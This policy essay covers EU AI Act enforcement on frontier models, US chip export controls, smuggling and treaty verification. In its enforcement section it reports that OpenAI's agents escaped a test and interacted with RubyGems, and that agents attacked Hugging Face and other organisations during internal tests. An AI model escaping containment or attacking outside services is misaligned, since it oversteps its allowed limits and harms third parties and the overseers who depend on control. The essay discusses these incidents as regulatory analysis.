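The Act's duties apply to a model's "provider", roughly the company that develops the model and offers it on the European market, whether for money or free. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

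Those rules do little about dangerous capabilities. The Act has stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
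- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The hypothetical model with 7 × 10^24 operations would fall below both thresholds, but only 30% below the European one, and later reinforcement learning could add enough computation to cross it. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

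The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. This avoids a gap in California's law, because a developer that uses distillation to reach a dangerous capability with little compute can still come under the strict rules, provided the AI Office notices the model.

Developers can skip most of the documentation for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic technical information. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The open-weight models that matter most for proliferation should therefore face the same rules as closed ones.

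A provider has to notify the Commission and document its precautions, but it doesn't need a licence to release a model.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office can go through five steps with a provider, although it doesn't have to use all of them.

1. **Request information.** The Office can demand documents and answers. Refusing, or giving a misleading answer, can lead to a fine by itself.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents aren't enough, or the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
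3. **Require measures.** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found.
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall.** The Commission can tell the provider to limit the model's availability in Europe or take it off the market.
5. **Fine.** The Commission can penalise a breach of the Act or a refusal at any of the earlier steps.

The second power is unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Office ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Office can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. By contrast, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute can examine only what developers agree to show them.

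The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, which comes close to a power to stop a release. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is a lower threshold than the imminent catastrophe required by Anthropic's draft bill. But the Commission has to know about the model in time, and it has to act first.

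The third and fourth steps come from the European Commission's *Article 93*, which also lets a provider offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. A provider's promise to fix something would become an enforceable rule that the provider could no longer change on its own.

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* separately lists the better-known cap of €35 million or 7%, which applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. A developer that secured its model weights poorly would face the 3% cap.

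For a company of OpenAI's size, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue is far above California's $1 million. OpenAI's reported quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion would come to $26.8 billion over a year, and 3% of that is about $800 million. If a hypothetical company gained $200 million by skipping safeguards, a fine of $800 million would cancel the expected gain if the chance of getting caught were one in four. However, the Commission uses revenue from the previous financial year, which lowers the cap for a fast-growing company. If revenue had been half as large that year, the cap would be about $400 million, and the chance of getting caught would have to be one in two. The Commission may also fine much less than the maximum.

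Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission both investigates and decides the case, so no independent judge reviews it until this last stage.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's requirement that developers "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is vague. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

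Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and send a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning about it. California requires companies to report such a theft only after somebody has been hurt.

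Developers still choose their own danger thresholds under the Code, but they have to justify them to the Office. The Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risk, so a company that cut the promised success rate of its filters from 95% to 70% the day before a release, as in the Californian example, would gain little in Europe. The Office could test the filters and decide that 70% was too low, even if the company's framework allowed it.

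Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. No leading Chinese developer was among them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers had signed by the time enforcement began.

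A company that refuses to sign the Code mainly faces more work and uncertainty. It has to persuade the Office that its own methods are adequate, and it should expect more questions. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, since the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Meta, which did not sign, can therefore choose its own methods but must still comply with the law.

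The Code's legal backing may make a difference for Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework and faced no penalty. Under the Code, Mistral must give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, and the Commission can fine it for failing to manage that risk.

### The objection that Europe is regulating itself out of the race

Kaplan also argued that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European businesses that want to build on it. Some of those businesses agree. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would slow European companies while American and Chinese ones moved ahead.

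The Commission gave them part of what they wanted. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the proposed delay did not directly affect them.

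Whether the objection holds for the strict duties depends on how much safety work costs compared with the model. If it costs €10 million a year, that is about 3% of a €300 million training run, which is unlikely to decide which developer leads. For a European challenger that crosses the threshold with a €30 million run, it is a third, while a rich American rival could easily afford the same amount. The Commission can raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and probably should, as long as it keeps designating smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

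Most European AI companies don't train frontier models. They build products on other companies' models, so they benefit when a provider has to document what it sells and investigate its failures. They would suffer if providers released models late in Europe or not at all, but that risk is a stronger argument for quick, predictable decisions by the Office than for dropping the duties.

### Four months of enforcement

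The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

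The EU asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent questions about safety only to some developers of the most advanced models, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Virkkunen asked good safety questions about how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The White House scores couldn't show how well companies protect their weights, but a regulator can check this without helping thieves if it keeps the companies' answers confidential.

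The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's agent attacks. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the first such public warning tied to specific incidents. By October the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about those incidents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

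*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered any model off the market.

At least one breach of the reporting duty seems clear. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report the Act required. But both that incident and the Hugging Face attack happened before 2 August, when the power to fine took effect, so OpenAI may argue that the Commission can't punish it for either.

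The Office is also small. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that polices frontier models has 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 more. If all of them joined that unit, it would have 74. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 by 2030.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient but the Office needs more money, expertise and political backing. The record so far fits that view. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case. An open-weight developer can catch up with a closed model in about that time.

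### Models that stay inside the company

The Act doesn't clearly cover the possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the agents attacked other organisations during internal tests. The Act regulates models that companies place on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the drafters had planned trials in mind, and an agent that breaks out of a simulated network doesn't fit the phrase very well.

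The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. This reading has some support in the Act, which requires providers to notify the Commission when they learn that a model will cross the threshold, and that can be long before release. A duty to assess risks would also be much less useful if it began only at release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

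Legal experts doubt the powers extend this far. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" and saw no consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) similarly notes that in academic research it can be unclear whether somebody has built a regulated "model" or "system".

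The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the developer later sells, because the test was part of making a product. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The Act's preamble says that a model used for "purely internal processes" does not count as placed on the market, provided that the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer that used a secret model to design its next public one might or might not qualify for this exception.

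If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models for internal use only, as some of their staff have discussed, the world's most dangerous models might be subject to the fewest duties in Europe. California's law is better in one respect, because its reporting duties cover internal use.

Even with a clear rule, the Office's enforcement powers would be unsuitable, because taking a model off the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that a company can shut one model down and switch to another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own training after its second pause.

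### Weights that are already in Europe

The Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are headquartered (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Chinese developer that posts weights for Europeans to download therefore legally has much the same duties as OpenAI. If its model poses systemic risk, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

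If the Commission decided that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous and told Z.AI to recall it, Z.AI could delete its own upload but not the copies on servers in Frankfurt or Paris. Article 93 lets the Commission make demands of the model's provider, not of everybody who has a copy. The Commission could fine Z.AI for refusing, but would have trouble collecting the money because the company has little property in Europe.

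The person who removes a model's safeguards probably isn't a provider either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the altered model in an attack, but nobody has a duty under the AI Act to keep that model safe.

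The Commission's best chance to intervene would have been in August, while Z.AI was still holding back the weights. The new procedural rules had entered into force a few days before Z.AI announced the model, so in principle the Commission could have ordered interim measures if it had found an apparent breach. There is no sign that it considered this, and it sent its first letters to developers only on 24 August. An order might have kept the model off Z.AI's European services, but to keep the weights out of Europe, Z.AI would have had to cancel the release everywhere, because anyone can download a file from a server in another country.

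A developer can also avoid most of the Act by staying out of the European market. A company that sells access to a closed model would give up customers in a union of about 450 million people, which gives the Commission influence over it. A company that gives its weights away and earns its money in China may lose almost no revenue by staying out.

Excluding the EU in a licence can offer little protection when a model's weights are open. Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, denies the right to use them to people living in the EU and companies based there. If someone builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, the guidelines can treat that seller as the provider, with all the duties that follow. Someone who downloads the weights to attack a European hospital isn't selling a product and is unlikely to comply with the licence.

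## Chip export controls and agreements between states

Even a developer that stays out of the European market needs chips, and most of the best chips depend on American technology. Export controls can therefore affect companies that never signed a pledge.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three firms supply almost all of the high-speed memory. The chips go into heavy servers that inspectors can count, and a large cluster uses as much electricity as a town. By contrast, the smallest version of GLM-5.3 is a 217 GB file that takes about half an hour to download over a fast home connection, and the sender keeps the original.

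American law also covers some chip shipments between other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence to be exported to Malaysia.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced the framework and formally repealed it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the export category for model weights. That category would not have covered an open model like GLM-5.3.

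### The American rules in December 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It changed the rules twice in 2026, in opposite directions.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Exporters have to show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

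In November the government closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent the best chips from data centres in other countries even though they couldn't buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now treats large rentals much like sales. It also adds a licence requirement for five countries where chips are especially likely to be diverted.

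| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the US to buyers in China | Case-by-case review |
| More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for a Chinese company's operations in other countries | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for an overseas data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Case-by-case review |
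| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US |

Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

"A lot of computing power" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would need over ten years to carry out 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, but only about 39 days for 10^24. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, while leaving enough for smaller models and fine-tuning.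 A developer could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though splitting one training run between them would be slow.

Licences haven't always led to deliveries. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that US records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

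China wants its companies to rely less on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allow each approved company up to 100,000 H200 chips, but that Beijing makes the companies keep most of them outside the mainland. By the autumn, the Chinese government was probably restricting legal H200 imports more than the American government was.

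### Smuggling and its penalties

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, more than two years earlier. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes.

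In a separate case, authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

The total may be much larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips. If each chip costs $40,000, the two prosecutions cover about 70,000 chips, less than a tenth of that estimate.

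The penalties are severe on paper. Criminal violations can bring 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler moves chips worth *V* at a markup of *m*. The gain is *mV* and the fine is 2*V*, so by the deterrence condition the fine is enough when

*p* > *m* / 2

At a 50% markup, the fine deters smuggling only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. The fine grows with the size of the deal, unlike California's, which is capped at $1 million, so it would work well if BIS caught even a third of smugglers. The two prosecutions involved only a small share of smuggled chips, which suggests that BIS catches fewer than a third, although the threat of prison may deter people whom a fine would not.

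There are also doubts about the officials who enforce the controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). BIS's announcement of its November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

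### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

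The available estimates of capacity fit these complaints. In a 2025 data set covering only some of the world's AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the US had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, which suggests that renting computing power abroad had been an important way around the shortage.

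Chinese companies still released strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed in 2026, and AISI's estimates suggest that the lag in cyber ability shortened, if it changed at all.

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers would have caught up completely with more chips. Critics answer that the shortage led those developers to train efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James argues that the H200s arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. The evidence fits both views, since nobody can know how China would have done with unlimited chips. It is also a poor guide to how well strict controls would work, because Chinese developers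 got so much computing power through smugglers and overseas data centres.

My best guess from this evidence is that the controls reduce how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve, but do less to prevent any one developer from training and publishing a strong model.

### Checking customers and locating chips

Cloud providers can see who rents their chips, so governments want them to check their customers as banks do. The January rule requires exporters to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The November rule also requires data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership.

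Companies can easily obscure who owns them. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such companies might try to use the November rule's exemption for buyers with American headquarters. Customer checks also work best on large orders, and someone who rents a few chips to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards looks much like any other small customer.

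The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods.

The signal method could rely on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because light can make a round trip of only 600 kilometres in that time. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the signal, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody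 extracts its key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

Some objections remain even if the technology works. A location check doesn't show who is using a chip, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. The loss of contact would alert the authorities, but by then the chip might be in China. Foreign buyers may also fear that tracking hides a back door. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about this in July 2025, and such fears could lead customers to buy Chinese chips that American rules don't cover.

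Congress may soon settle part of the dispute. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that its interest in Nvidia grew after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November over allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

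### What nuclear and biological treaties can teach

Export controls don't need China's consent, but they also don't limit what American companies build. An agreement between states could limit both. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which works together with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN Security Council:

1. **A ban.** States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.
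2. **Declared material.** Each non-nuclear state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors check that none is missing. They look especially for losses of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.
4. **Referral.** If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

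Each part of the nuclear non-proliferation system has failed at least once. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they mainly checked the sites it had declared. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, despite sanctions. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a penalty. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

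The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea, but his customers still needed uranium, precision parts and years of work. Someone who gets a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

In this respect weights are more like germs, which anyone with a sample can grow. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on such weapons. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets and still miss cheats, since vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same equipment.

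AI inspectors would have the same difficulty with software, because training a helpful model and training a dangerous one can look identical from outside. They would have an easier time with large data centres, which are hard to hide.

### Proposals for computing limits

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster below the limit wouldn't be much use for breaking the ban. But 16 chips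 fit in two servers, so a hidden cluster slightly above the limit would be hard to find, and inspectors would depend on chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold, but a network of national safety institutes would audit them and could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. This version allows much more useful work, but it requires inspectors to examine the models themselves and states to agree on what counts as unacceptable.

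A treaty could instead ban only the publication of the weights of dangerous models. Nobody would have to search for breaches, because an open release is public. But states would have to test models before release.

For limits on training, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could check a developer's claims without watching everything:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
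2. The developer keeps records of the data and code for every training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training, to see whether the records really produce those fingerprints.
4. States track chip ownership so that nobody can build a second, undeclared cluster.

If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of the declared chips and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

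1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a run used 1% of a country's chips, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of discovering it by examining 300 chips. A small team could therefore check a very large stock, but only if the country had declared all of it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies hadn't been built or thoroughly tested. Compliance mechanisms built into new chips also wouldn't cover the millions of ordinary chips already in use.

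Speed is another problem. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear treaty's 90-day notice period, a state with 100,000 H100s could give notice, remove the monitors on the last day and finish a 10^26 FLOP training run about a month later. Inspectors would have found no violation. Other states would need to have a response ready, such as cutting off the supply of new chips.

### Falling costs and released models

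A fixed computing threshold gets weaker every year, because developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

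after *t* months. A dangerous ability that now needs 10^26 operations would need 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in about four and a half. Their range was 5 to 14 months per halving, so the drop from 10^26 to 10^24 could take under three years or almost eight. Distillation could shorten this further.

Treaty members could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This would keep the threshold effective for longer, but ideas are even harder to monitor than files, and many scientists would object to a ban on studying algorithms. A more modest aim is to gain a few years to improve defences.

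Chip controls and treaties can do very little about models that are already public. Two H200s have enough memory to hold the smallest version of GLM-5.3. Under the November limit, a data centre could rent 760 H200s to Chinese companies, enough to run about 380 copies. A treaty that covered only clusters above 16 H100s would not cover an attacker with two chips. A shortage of chips could still limit an attacker who wanted to run tens of thousands of copies at once.

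### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US government treats chips mainly as a matter of competition and national security. BIS restricts sales and has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The administration has been hostile to global regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. But that same week, Trump proposed using an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

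In 2025 China's government proposed a global AI organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. It emphasises equal access to the technology and objects to American chip controls. In July 2026 it denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Those objections make chip-based verification harder to negotiate, because Beijing would have to trust monitoring equipment in hardware that Washington has used against it. The controls also allow Washington to offer access to chips in exchange for inspections.

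Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have endorsed a cap on computing power. Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over export controls when he met Xi in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The two governments' clearest common position on AI risk dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed, with no provision for inspections, that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
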